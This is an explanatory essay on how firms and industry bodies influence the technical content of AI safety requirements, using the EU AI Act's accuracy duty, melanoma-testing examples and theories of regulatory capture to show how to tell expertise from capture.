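# How industry bodies shape the technical content of AI safety requirements

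## How a general duty becomes a testable requirement

AI laws and government policies mostly state general duties, such as managing risks properly, using suitable data, or building a system that is accurate enough for its purpose. Nobody can test a product against these duties until someone decides what to measure, how to measure it, and what result is good enough. In the European Union, expert committees make many of these decisions by writing technical standards. In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST publishes voluntary guidance and prepares drafts for standards bodies. In the United Kingdom, ministries consult firms, and public buyers write requirements into contracts.

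Firms usually help write requirements through an industry intermediary, a body that stands between them and rule-makers. Officials often lack the firms' knowledge of how their systems behave and what a given test would cost. But the firms will also have to meet the requirement, so they have a stake in making it cheap to meet, or expensive for a competitor. Their involvement can improve a rule, skew it in their favor, or do both.

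### The accuracy duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. Others belong to products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Article 15 requires both kinds to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers, the firms that develop a system and place it on the market, must also declare its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

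The article specifies no figure or metric. *Recital 74* (European Commission), in the Act's preamble, gives a little guidance by tying the level to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This approach is common in EU product law, where legislators set the required result and leave the means to technical documents, which are easier to revise. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that this division is harder to maintain for AI than for lifts or machinery, because choosing how to measure a model involves deciding which errors matter.

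In machine learning, accuracy means only the share of all predictions that are correct. In *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, Davenport illustrates how this measure misleads with two tests for a cancer that occurs in 1% of people. Test A always reports "no cancer", so it is wrong 1% of the time. Test B flags every cancer but also raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people, so it is wrong 1.98% of the time. Test A is therefore more accurate, although it is useless because it never detects the cancer.

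Among 10,000 people, test A misses all 100 cancers, while test B finds all 100 but raises false alarms for 198 healthy people. Test B's accuracy is 98%, its recall (the share of real cancers it finds) is 100%, and its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) is 100 out of 298, or about 34%. A seller could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Ranking the two tests therefore requires a judgement about harm. If a missed cancer counts U times as much as a false alarm, test A scores 100U units of harm and test B scores 198, so B is better whenever U is above 1.98. Ranking them by accuracy amounts to setting U at 1. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a weight of this sort and add that using one assumes a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically contested.

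The European Commission's (2025) formal order to the standards bodies, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, defines accuracy as the capability of a system "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and treats statistical accuracy as one of several possible metrics. The resulting standard must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics, so providers largely choose their own metrics.

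A separate problem is that a model can score well on average and badly on a group that the test set barely contains. Developers usually respond with stratified sampling, which keeps chosen characteristics in the same proportions across the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, using melanoma as their example, explain that balancing sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once takes a very large dataset. The common shortcut is to balance each characteristic separately, which can still give a poor estimate for a combined group such as Black women. If one person in 100 has cancer, a test set drawn from ordinary patients needs about 10,000 people to contain 100 cancers. Requiring separate results for four equal groups, with 100 cancers in each, would raise that to about 40,000. Letting providers assemble known cancers from hospital archives would cost far less, but the results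 would reveal less about performance in an ordinary clinic.

Then someone has to set the pass mark. If it is based on human performance at the same task, the human could be the average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also make the level depend on the system's role: software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologist, while software that only supplements a visit to a general practitioner might do with less. Statistical uncertainty makes the pass mark even harder to set. If the required recall is 90% and a model finds 95 of 100 cancers in the test set, the estimate passes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%, so the same model would fail if the lower end of the interval had to reach 90%. With 950 found out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93% to 96% and the model passes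 under either rule, but the test needs ten times as many cases.

The last question is who checks that a product or system meets its requirements. This check is called conformity assessment, and either the provider or an outside body can carry it out. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows the rules as adopted in 2024, parts of which an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since changed. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own system. A melanoma detector would probably go through the outside assessment that EU medical-device law already requires. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may check its own system if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. The text of a standard therefore affects both what a biometrics firm must show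 and whether an outside assessor reviews the evidence.

### How much a standard is likely to settle

A requirement is testable when two competent checkers would reach the same result. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a checklist that separates the parts of the duty that already allow a yes-or-no answer from those that need judgement in context. A checker can say yes or no to whether the provider has documented its system's accuracy, error rates and limits, but needs judgement to decide whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use, which is the part a patient depends on.

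Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to be mostly procedural and to leave the hard choices to providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies, because standards bodies tend to avoid openly moral questions and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The draft's brief fits that expectation. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as requirements and guidance "not specific to any particular sector". The accuracy part is also at an early stage. It was at first to share a document with robustness, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German national standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a separate part.

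Other proposals divide the work differently. Galisai (2026), of Sapienza University in Rome, proposes general standards that fix the process and the form of the evidence, with profiles for each sector that fix the thresholds. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, accepts that useful general criteria are hard to derive for so broad a law, and recommends a general principle for working out the appropriate level. Under either proposal, someone must still set each sector's numerical thresholds, and will need data that the sector's firms mostly hold.

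### What force the answers have

The answers can appear in several kinds of document, which differ a good deal in force. The international bodies ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Guidance is advice that a public authority issues itself, such as the *Accuracy guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, which has a section on selecting metrics. A procurement criterion is a condition or scoring rule that a public buyer puts in a tender.

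| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Position of a firm that departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN or CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, with a legal presumption once the EU's Official Journal cites it | Must prove compliance in some other way |
| Other standard | ISO/IEC or another standards body | Voluntary, unless a law, certificate or contract refers to it | Free to do so, but may lose customers |
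| Guidance | A regulator or public agency | Advisory | No direct penalty, though a regulator may ask for reasons |
| Procurement criterion | A public buyer | A contract term for the winning bidder | Loses marks or the bid; after signature, may be in breach of contract |

The presumption in the first row is valuable because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, it shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who must show that a product following the standard breaks the law. The Commission announced the first citation of an AI Act standard on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. That standard covers quality management, and providers still have no such presumption for accuracy.

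Voluntary standards can gain force in other ways. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* describes governments that write a standard into legislation, large customers that demand certificates from suppliers, and a world trade agreement that encourages countries to base technical rules on international standards. None of these guarantees adoption, and the 50 standards experts interviewed for the paper reported low adoption of international AI standards overall. A procurement criterion works more directly but affects only the firms that want the contract. If a hospital trust's tender requires 95% recall, the winning supplier must meet that figure, but firms selling elsewhere need not.

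### Who joins, who pays and who writes

Four kinds of intermediary carry firms' knowledge and preferences into these documents.

Committees of experts write and agree the text of standards. JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, brings together Europe's national standards bodies to write common standards, and CENELEC does the same for electrical and electronic technology. At world level, ISO and IEC, the general and electrotechnical standards organisations, work on AI through a joint committee, SC 42. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that those bodies consist mostly of companies. According to the European Commission, its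 officials attend meetings as observers and counsellors and take no part in the drafting.

Employers typically pay for their experts' time on standards committees, which is easier for a large firm than for a charity. Standards bodies also raise money by selling documents. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed the draft on human oversight from €105.20 while it was open for public comment. Public funds offset some of these costs. The Commission gives grants to CEN and CENELEC, and StandICT.eu, a support programme for digital standards, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, roughly €8,000 each.

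Trade associations represent the firms in a sector, which fund them through subscriptions. techUK, for example, represents the UK technology industry. An association's staff typically draft a position, members comment on it, and the association sends the result to the official writing the rule. In Britain, that official may well work at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy. The ministry controls the final document, but it can copy a well-drafted paragraph from the association's submission unchanged.

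In a consortium, organisations pool money or staff for a shared technical task. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on the safety of advanced models, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, builds benchmarks. Members generally fund such bodies, and members' engineers and consortium staff do the writing. They have no duty to seek the wider consensus that a standards body needs, but Roberts and Ziosi observe that the output still often works much like a formal standard. Some consortia belong to a public agency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and supports standards work, has its own AI consortium. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* lists this consortium among the sources of input for drafts that NIST writes.

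A supplier forum is a meeting or standing group in which a public buyer asks possible suppliers what they can deliver, often before it publishes a tender. The buyer pays to run the forum, and suppliers attend at their own expense. The buyer writes the criteria, but it may know the market only through the suppliers who attend. If one of them says that 95% recall is unattainable, the buyer will find it hard to disagree without test results from another source.

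### How this differs from lobbying over the law

Firms also lobby legislators, often through the same associations, but over different questions. For the AI Act, these included which uses belong on the high-risk list and whether an accuracy duty should exist, and elected politicians voted on the outcome. Once the law is in force, the remaining work is to set metrics, test sets and pass marks, and the people who do it make their case to a committee or an official with measurements and draft clauses.

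Technical work of this sort also involves policy choices, so the line between the two is blurred. The Act's neighbouring duty on data, for example, requires "appropriate" practices for finding and reducing bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that standards bodies with mainly technical expertise must decide what counts as appropriate. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, likewise describes the task of CEN and CENELEC as including "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

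Instructions to standards bodies can also address an objection to the draft law. In early 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) told the EU that the draft law was wrong to rely on accuracy, since a cancer test with a high accuracy score could still miss fatal cases. Legislators kept the word "accuracy", but the Commission dealt with the problem in its instructions to the standards bodies by defining accuracy as the ability to do the task.

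## Influence, expertise and capture: how to tell them apart

Firms can improve a rule and skew it at the same time, even within one clause, so evidence that they did one does not refute a claim that they did the other. A researcher can check the premises of each claim one at a time.

### What counts as capture

Critics call the skewing regulatory capture, an idea that grew out of the study of American railways, airlines and utilities. Its best-known text is "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler and Claire Friedland had earlier studied electricity regulation and found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022). Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

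An industry may want regulation because the state can keep competitors out, for example by requiring a licence to practise an occupation. The public rarely opposes such rules because each person loses little. Suppose a licensing rule costs ten million customers €1 each and five firms share the proceeds equally. No customer will spend a day opposing a loss of €1, but each firm has €2 million at stake.

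In a 2006 review of research on regulatory capture, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. Capture in the broad sense occurs when special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and in the narrow sense when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Neither sense fits a technical committee well. The broad sense would count nearly every standard as captured, because industry affects nearly all of them, while the narrow sense would leave out most AI firms, which are not regulated monopolies.

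Carpenter and Moss give a more usable definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. One bad clause is therefore not enough to show capture, and neither is a rule that happens to suit the industry, since officials can produce such a rule by mistake or as a by-product of serving the public.

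Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the good a rule does, but the rule still leaves the public better off than no rule would. In strong capture, the public would do better with no rule, or with a completely new one. Suppose a testing rule would bring benefits worth 100 at a cost of 40, a net gain of 60. If firms dilute it so that the benefits fall to 60 and the costs to 35, the net gain is 25 and the capture is weak. If the benefits fall to 20 and the costs only to 30, the public loses 10 and the capture is strong. Because the scale measures the public's loss rather than the firms' motives, a rule written entirely to please an industry can still be only weakly captured. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter explain that the difference matters because people who saw capture as total tended to prescribe deregulation,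 which would lose the remaining benefit of a weakly captured rule.

Stigler worried mostly about rules that were too strict on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make compliance cheaper by weakening a rule or its enforcement below what the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Both forms could occur in an AI standard, which might require a test too expensive for small firms or too vague to keep poor products off the market.

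### Control through information

Older theories of capture mostly assume that an official gives way to a campaign contribution, a threat, the prospect of a job or something similar. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture as gaining control over a rule through excessive information and the burden of dealing with it. This process works even on officials who are determined to resist.

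US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law does not limit how long a comment can be, whereas appeal courts limit the length of briefs. A firm can therefore send an agency hundreds of pages of technical detail and back each point with a threat to sue. Every added page takes opponents time to read. Public-interest groups with little money drop out, partly because donors and newspapers have no interest in such details, and the agency is left with one side's material. A firm can have this effect without acting in bad faith, simply by answering every technical question at length. Groups with little money can also use the method if they have better information or care enough about the issue.

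Wagner's evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Before proposing a rule on hazardous air pollutants, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Industry then sent more than 76% of the formal comments. Between the proposed and final versions of a rule, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened it and two that strengthened it.

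These figures are stronger evidence of unequal access than of harm. Wagner presumes that the changes that weakened the rules responded to industry's demands, but some may have corrected requirements that no factory could meet. Wagner also reports that the legal scholar Steven Croley reviewed the theory of information capture and found little or no support for it.

### Four tests for a claim of capture

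Much of the older research inferred capture from a rule's effects. Stigler explicitly argued that researchers should deduce a policy's true aims from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so researchers who look for winners will always find some.

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter applies the warning to rules that match an industry's wishes. Such a match does not prove capture, because the industry's interest may coincide with the public's on that point, officials may have had good reason to give weight to some feature of the firms, or the firms may have made their views known, as anyone is entitled to do.

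According to Carpenter and Moss, a claim of capture must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it, and show industry action and intent that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. For a technical requirement, the purpose stated in the law can usually stand in for the public interest. The three conditions and Carpenter's warning together give four tests.

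| Test | Evidence that would help to meet it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's interest differs from the rule's purpose | Cost estimates or test results showing what firms would save under a weaker text, or gain from a barrier to rivals | The general fact that firms seek profit |
| Industry acted on the text | Signed amendments, draft clauses, emails, records of meetings | A seat on the committee |
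| The text moved away from the purpose | Successive drafts, and trials showing which products each draft lets through | A final text that industry likes |
| No better explanation exists | Recorded reasons, the views of members without a stake, independent checks of what was feasible | A change that came soon after industry asked for it |

Critics can easily allege capture without testing whether it happened, as the use of one famous letter shows. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested observer's prediction. The letter is good evidence of what a railway might want, but it doesn't show what the commission did.

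The last test is usually the hardest. Suppose a committee is writing the accuracy standard for software that detects melanoma. Its first draft requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall to be at least 90%. A trade association objects, and the second draft requires only that the recall estimate reach 90%. Three of the tests seem easy to meet, because the association's members save money, their amendment is on file, and the requirement is easier to pass. The table below gives the chance that a poor model and a good one would pass under each draft, and under a stricter alternative.

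| Pass rule | Poor model, true recall 85% | Good model, true recall 95% |
|---|---|---|
| First draft: lower end at least 90%, 100 cancers in the test | Under 0.1% | About 44% |
| Second draft: estimate at least 90%, 100 cancers | About 10% | About 99% |
| Alternative: lower end at least 90%, 1,000 cancers | Almost never | Almost always |

The association had a point, since the first draft would reject a good model more than half the time. But the second draft lets through one poor model in ten, and the committee could have answered the objection by enlarging the test instead. If melanoma occurs in 1% of patients, the larger test would need about 100,000 people instead of 10,000. A researcher would want to know whether anyone proposed it, what it would have cost, and who argued against it. The capture claim becomes much weaker if hospitals said that collecting the cases would delay useful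 software by several years, and much stronger if a cancer registry offered the cases and the firms talked the committee out of using them.

Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent to call something capture, and accept that they will miss some real cases as a result. They name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market until its abolition, as probably the closest American case to a full demonstration, but even there they find the proof of industry's action and intent incomplete. Wagner's theory doesn't require intent. If firms supplied the information that changed a text but nobody can show what they intended, the result may be information capture in Wagner's sense without being capture in Carpenter and Moss's. Because committees often meet in private, a failure to prove intent is weak evidence that there was none.

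### The argument from expertise

The case for involving firms rests on three premises: officials lack knowledge they need to write a workable requirement, firms have that knowledge, and officials can get it only by letting firms take part.

The claim that officials lack knowledge is well supported. Wagner quotes an EPA official who said that without early help from industry the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous", because its staff did not fully understand what they were regulating. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) see a similar "technical deficit" in AI, which they say is why nearly all governments that regulate AI have turned to outside standards bodies. Clark works at the AI company Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments fill this gap.

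The technical deficit does not extend to every decision. Engineers have no special authority to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, and Hadfield and Clark call handing such choices to industry a "democratic deficit". The size of the technical deficit depends partly on budgets, since governments can hire engineers.

Whether firms hold the missing knowledge depends on what it is. A provider knows its own unpublished test results, its costs and the faults its customers report. Hospitals know more about how doctors respond to false alarms, and university researchers may know more about statistics. Firms also may not supply the knowledge they hold. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that businesses' comments on US AI policy contained less evidence for their length than other groups' comments. The businesses may have known more than they wrote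 down, but officials can use only the information they receive.

The claim that firms must take part is the weakest of the three, because "taking part" covers very different roles. A firm can answer questions, hand over data, comment on a draft, sit on a committee, vote, or write the text. The argument from expertise justifies giving firms whatever role is needed to obtain their knowledge. Courts hear expert witnesses without asking them to write the judgment, and a regulator can consult firms without asking them to write the requirements. It can also require firms to disclose test results, or it can pay an independent laboratory to repeat the tests.

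Still, there are practical reasons to let firms go further. A legal power to demand data yields only what officials know to ask for, and engineers often notice a problem only when they see the exact wording. Suppose a draft requires a new accuracy test for "each version of the model". Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI developers now change their models almost every week. An official who did not know this could write a rule nobody could follow, and one comment from an engineer would prevent it.

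The engineer might then offer a replacement that requires a new test only after "a change that the provider considers significant". The engineer's objection to the old wording drew on expert knowledge, but the replacement would let the provider decide when to test. An official could accept the objection without adopting the engineer's wording, perhaps by writing a clause that requires a new test whenever results on a fixed set of cases shift by more than a stated amount.

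Firms also have good reason to want to do the drafting. One corporate official quoted by Wagner described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". A lawyer who advised clients to supply draft language explained that whatever the agency leaves in "reflects your thinking and has your perspective". Such a draft may well be better informed than anything the agency would have written, but it also makes the company's preferences the default, which others must notice and argue against.

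### Two imagined committees

Counting industry's seats can mislead, as applying both arguments to two imagined committees shows. Each committee has 20 members and is writing the accuracy standard for melanoma software.

Fourteen members of the industry-majority committee work for firms. The committee produces a strict text that requires each product to be tested on 100,000 ordinary patients. If testing costs €20 a person, each test costs €2 million. That is 0.5% of annual sales for a firm that sells €400 million a year, but half the annual sales of a start-up that sells €4 million.

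A critic who expects industry to weaken rules would find nothing wrong here, but a reader of Stigler would suspect a barrier to competitors. The membership list and the strictness of the text aren't enough to show who is right. Large firms stand to gain from the test's high fixed cost, and their employees voted for it. But the test also protects patients, so it may have brought the text closer to its purpose. The firms may have wanted a demanding standard because hospitals would trust it, in which case their interest and the public's coincide.

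The decisive evidence would be how the majority responded to a cheaper way to get the same protection. For example, a public body could collect the cases once, keep them secret and test every product on them. If someone proposed this and the majority rejected it without a technical reason, that would point to the older kind of capture, which creates barriers to entry. The capture would probably be weak, because patients would still be better off with the standard than without it. If the majority showed that a shared test set would soon leak and become useless, the strict text would look more like sound expertise.

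Firms' expertise may justify giving them seats on this committee but not a majority, because two or three engineers could have explained the cost and difficulty of the test. Having fourteen votes gives the firms more power but does not necessarily give the committee more knowledge.

On the dependent committee, only three members work for firms, but they draft everything because nobody else can. The other 17, who include officials, doctors and patients' representatives, can outvote them at any time. The draft lets providers test their software on known cancers from hospital archives, which is far cheaper. The 17 ask a few questions and approve the draft.

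This committee looks safer, and the argument from expertise is strongest here. The committee needs the firms because they have knowledge the other members lack, but that gap also makes the firms hard to check. No other member can tell whether archive cases are a reasonable compromise or a way to hide poor results.

The four tests are also harder to apply. The firms have an interest in cheap testing, and they certainly acted on the text, since they wrote it, but there is no earlier draft to compare it with. A researcher would need another comparison, such as a standard from a neighbouring field or an outside trial. If a laboratory tested the same software both ways and found recall of 95% on archive cases but 82% in ordinary clinics, the text would clearly be allowing products that its purpose should exclude. If the figures were 95% and 94%, the cheaper method would look like a good idea.

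Suppose the gap is large and the firms did not know about it, having used archive data for years and trusted it. The case would not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that capture be intentional, but patients would be no better protected, and the cause would still be the committee's dependence on one source of information. A remedy aimed at bad faith, such as a rule on declaring interests, would do little. Funding for an independent trial would help more, as would a committee member able to rewrite the clause.

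### How firms reach AI policy

Writing the text is only one way to influence it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues made an early attempt to map the channels of influence in AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels, asked what was missing, and then asked which channels mattered most.

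| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which issues officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy: arguing a case directly to officials | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through researchers | 10 |
| Information management: shaping what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials' deference to prestigious firms | 7 |
| Media capture: influence through the press | 7 |

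The counts record how many interviews a channel came up in, not how often firms use it or how well it works. Showing people a list also tends to shape their answers. The study does establish that informed outsiders saw influence well beyond formal submissions. Some of that influence would leave no trace in a committee's records, because if a firm has persuaded everyone that recall is the only number worth discussing, nobody will propose an amendment about false alarms.

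Most of the interviewees who discussed the content of policy feared weak or absent rules more than excessive ones. Yet most did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, which illustrates how hard it is to show that a policy has departed from "the public interest" in general. It is easier to judge whether a specific clause serves its stated purpose.

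*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from AI Accountability Lab, is a newer and larger study with a similar limit. It sorts corporate influence into 27 patterns and finds 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The cases are evidence that firms acted, but to show capture, a researcher would still have to trace each one to the text of a requirement and rule out other explanations.

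Safety work is itself an important channel for industry influence on technical requirements. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. For instance, a developer might publish a safety benchmark, report a good score, and suggest that officials accept the score in place of an outside inspection. Even if the benchmark is sound, a charge of capture depends on whether it measures the risk the rule is meant to control, and whether it adds to independent checks or replaces them. If it replaces them, the firm has both supplied useful knowledge and weakened the oversight it faces.

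### Whether a public regulator would be safer

Several writers doubt that moving the work from industry bodies to a public regulator would prevent capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, changing information they would need to regulate AI well, so they turn to the regulated firms for it, and large technology companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson also cites Metcalf (2025), whose *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* warns that rules made in the name of safety are open to capture too. Ball adds that a central AI regulator could fall under the influence of other groups, such as professions whose work AI threatens. A medical association that feared for its members' income could demand a pass mark that no software could meet and present the demand as concern for patients.

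These arguments establish a risk, and the four tests apply to them as much as to the critics of industry. An accusation of capture can also be a lobbying tool, so some caution is due. Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere when they make this accusation against regulation they would prefer to avoid.

Dickinson's remedy is to rely mainly on general law, such as negligence and fraud, which courts develop case by case. That leaves less for an industry to capture in advance. But courts rule only after the harm has happened, and a judge deciding whether a provider was negligent about a missed melanoma still needs to know what level of accuracy was reasonable, and will hear about it from experts the parties have hired.

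Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee competing private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the technology. Developers that can choose their certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one, and Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark would make the arrangement compulsory. Governments would set the required outcomes, and firms would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator, which would work out how to achieve them. Governments would audit the regulators against those outcomes.

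Of these proposals, Hadfield and Clark's most directly addresses the argument from expertise, because it tries to obtain technical skill without letting the regulated firms choose the goals that skill serves. But it depends on the government being able to state an outcome precisely enough to audit, and officials would again need the firms' data to do that.

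## Standards with legal effect: the procedure under the EU AI Act

A harmonised standard begins as a private document and gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, the Commission orders the standard, private standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks it. Firms can try to influence the text at most of the steps below, but their powers vary by step.

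| Step | Who writes or decides | Who else may comment, object or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after an opinion from a committee of member states | Standards bodies and EU-funded stakeholder groups comment beforehand |
| Acceptance | CEN and CENELEC | Either body may refuse |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Commission officials advise but have no vote |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments and vote | Anyone in a member country may comment |
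| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Enough votes against stop the standard |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | The Commission may decline to cite the standard |
| Presumption of conformity | Providers choose whether to follow the standard | Authorities may still prove that a product breaks the law |
| Formal objection | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation | Only a member state or the European Parliament may object |

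### Ordering and drafting a standard

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, about a year before legislators adopted the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. In June 2025 it replaced that request with one that follows the Act's final text. The European Commission asked for standards in the same ten areas as before:

1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
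3. record-keeping through logs
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management for providers, including monitoring of products already on the market
10. conformity assessment

The request also requires the standards to contain, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". CEN and CENELEC must report every three months, including on how they have involved small firms and societal groups. But the Commission cannot force them to accept a request. If they had refused the 2025 request, it would have lapsed.

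JTC 21 divides the drafting among working groups. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes separate groups for operational matters (such as risk management), engineering matters (such as datasets and bias), foundational and societal matters (such as accuracy and human oversight), and cybersecurity.

Seven European Commission officials follow the work as counsellors. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that these officials help the experts understand the Act and warn them early of problems that would prevent citation. The Commission considers that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the procedure and fits the law.

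### From public comment to citation

The first AI Act standard to complete the procedure was EN 18286, which describes the quality-management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, according to ETUC. At this stage, anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without belonging to it. National timetables vary. DIN, the German body, published its bilingual edition of the draft on 20 February and took comments until 20 April, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The same source lists the draft at prices from €149.80.

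CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote closed on 11 June. Only national standards bodies vote, so a company or charity that wants to stop a text has to persuade its national body to vote against it. The members' rules also govern how they turn an approved standard into a national one.

The Commission then assesses the text. It often hires outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it relies on its AI Office and its in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre. They use a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the standard agrees with EU law, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether others could reproduce its tests. Under the checklist, the standard's requirements should also address the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources.

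The assessment of EN 18286 ended with a Commission decision that the Official Journal published on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Each cited standard has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it believes the standard does not fully satisfy the law. A patients' group that considers a cited standard too weak must therefore persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

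The Commission's assessment limits what firms can achieve through the drafting, but it works better against ambiguous tests than against lenient thresholds. An official can reject a test that two laboratories would carry out differently. But if an accuracy standard accepted a recall of 85% where hospitals wanted 90%, the official could compare that figure only with the word "appropriate" in the Act, and would need outside medical evidence to reject it.

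### Two judgments on the status of standards

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on the legal effect of harmonised standards, which private bodies write. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over crushed stone for a building, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law. The Commission says the judgment makes it responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and for checking final drafts before citation. It responded by revising its template for requesting standards and writing guidance for the officials who check them. It also moved its citations of standards from the Official Journal's information series to the legislation series.

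In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law and these standards are part of EU law due to their legal effects. The Commission's 2025 request accordingly acknowledges that the public may ask for access to the finished AI standards.

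In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that the drafting should also be open, with the public able to see JTC 21's minutes and working documents and its experts' affiliations.

The Commission disagrees. It argues that a draft is not yet part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. On this view, the 2024 judgment creates no overriding public interest in disclosing drafts, experts' contributions, agendas or minutes. The Commission therefore believes it must refuse access under the usual exception for commercial interests, because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC.

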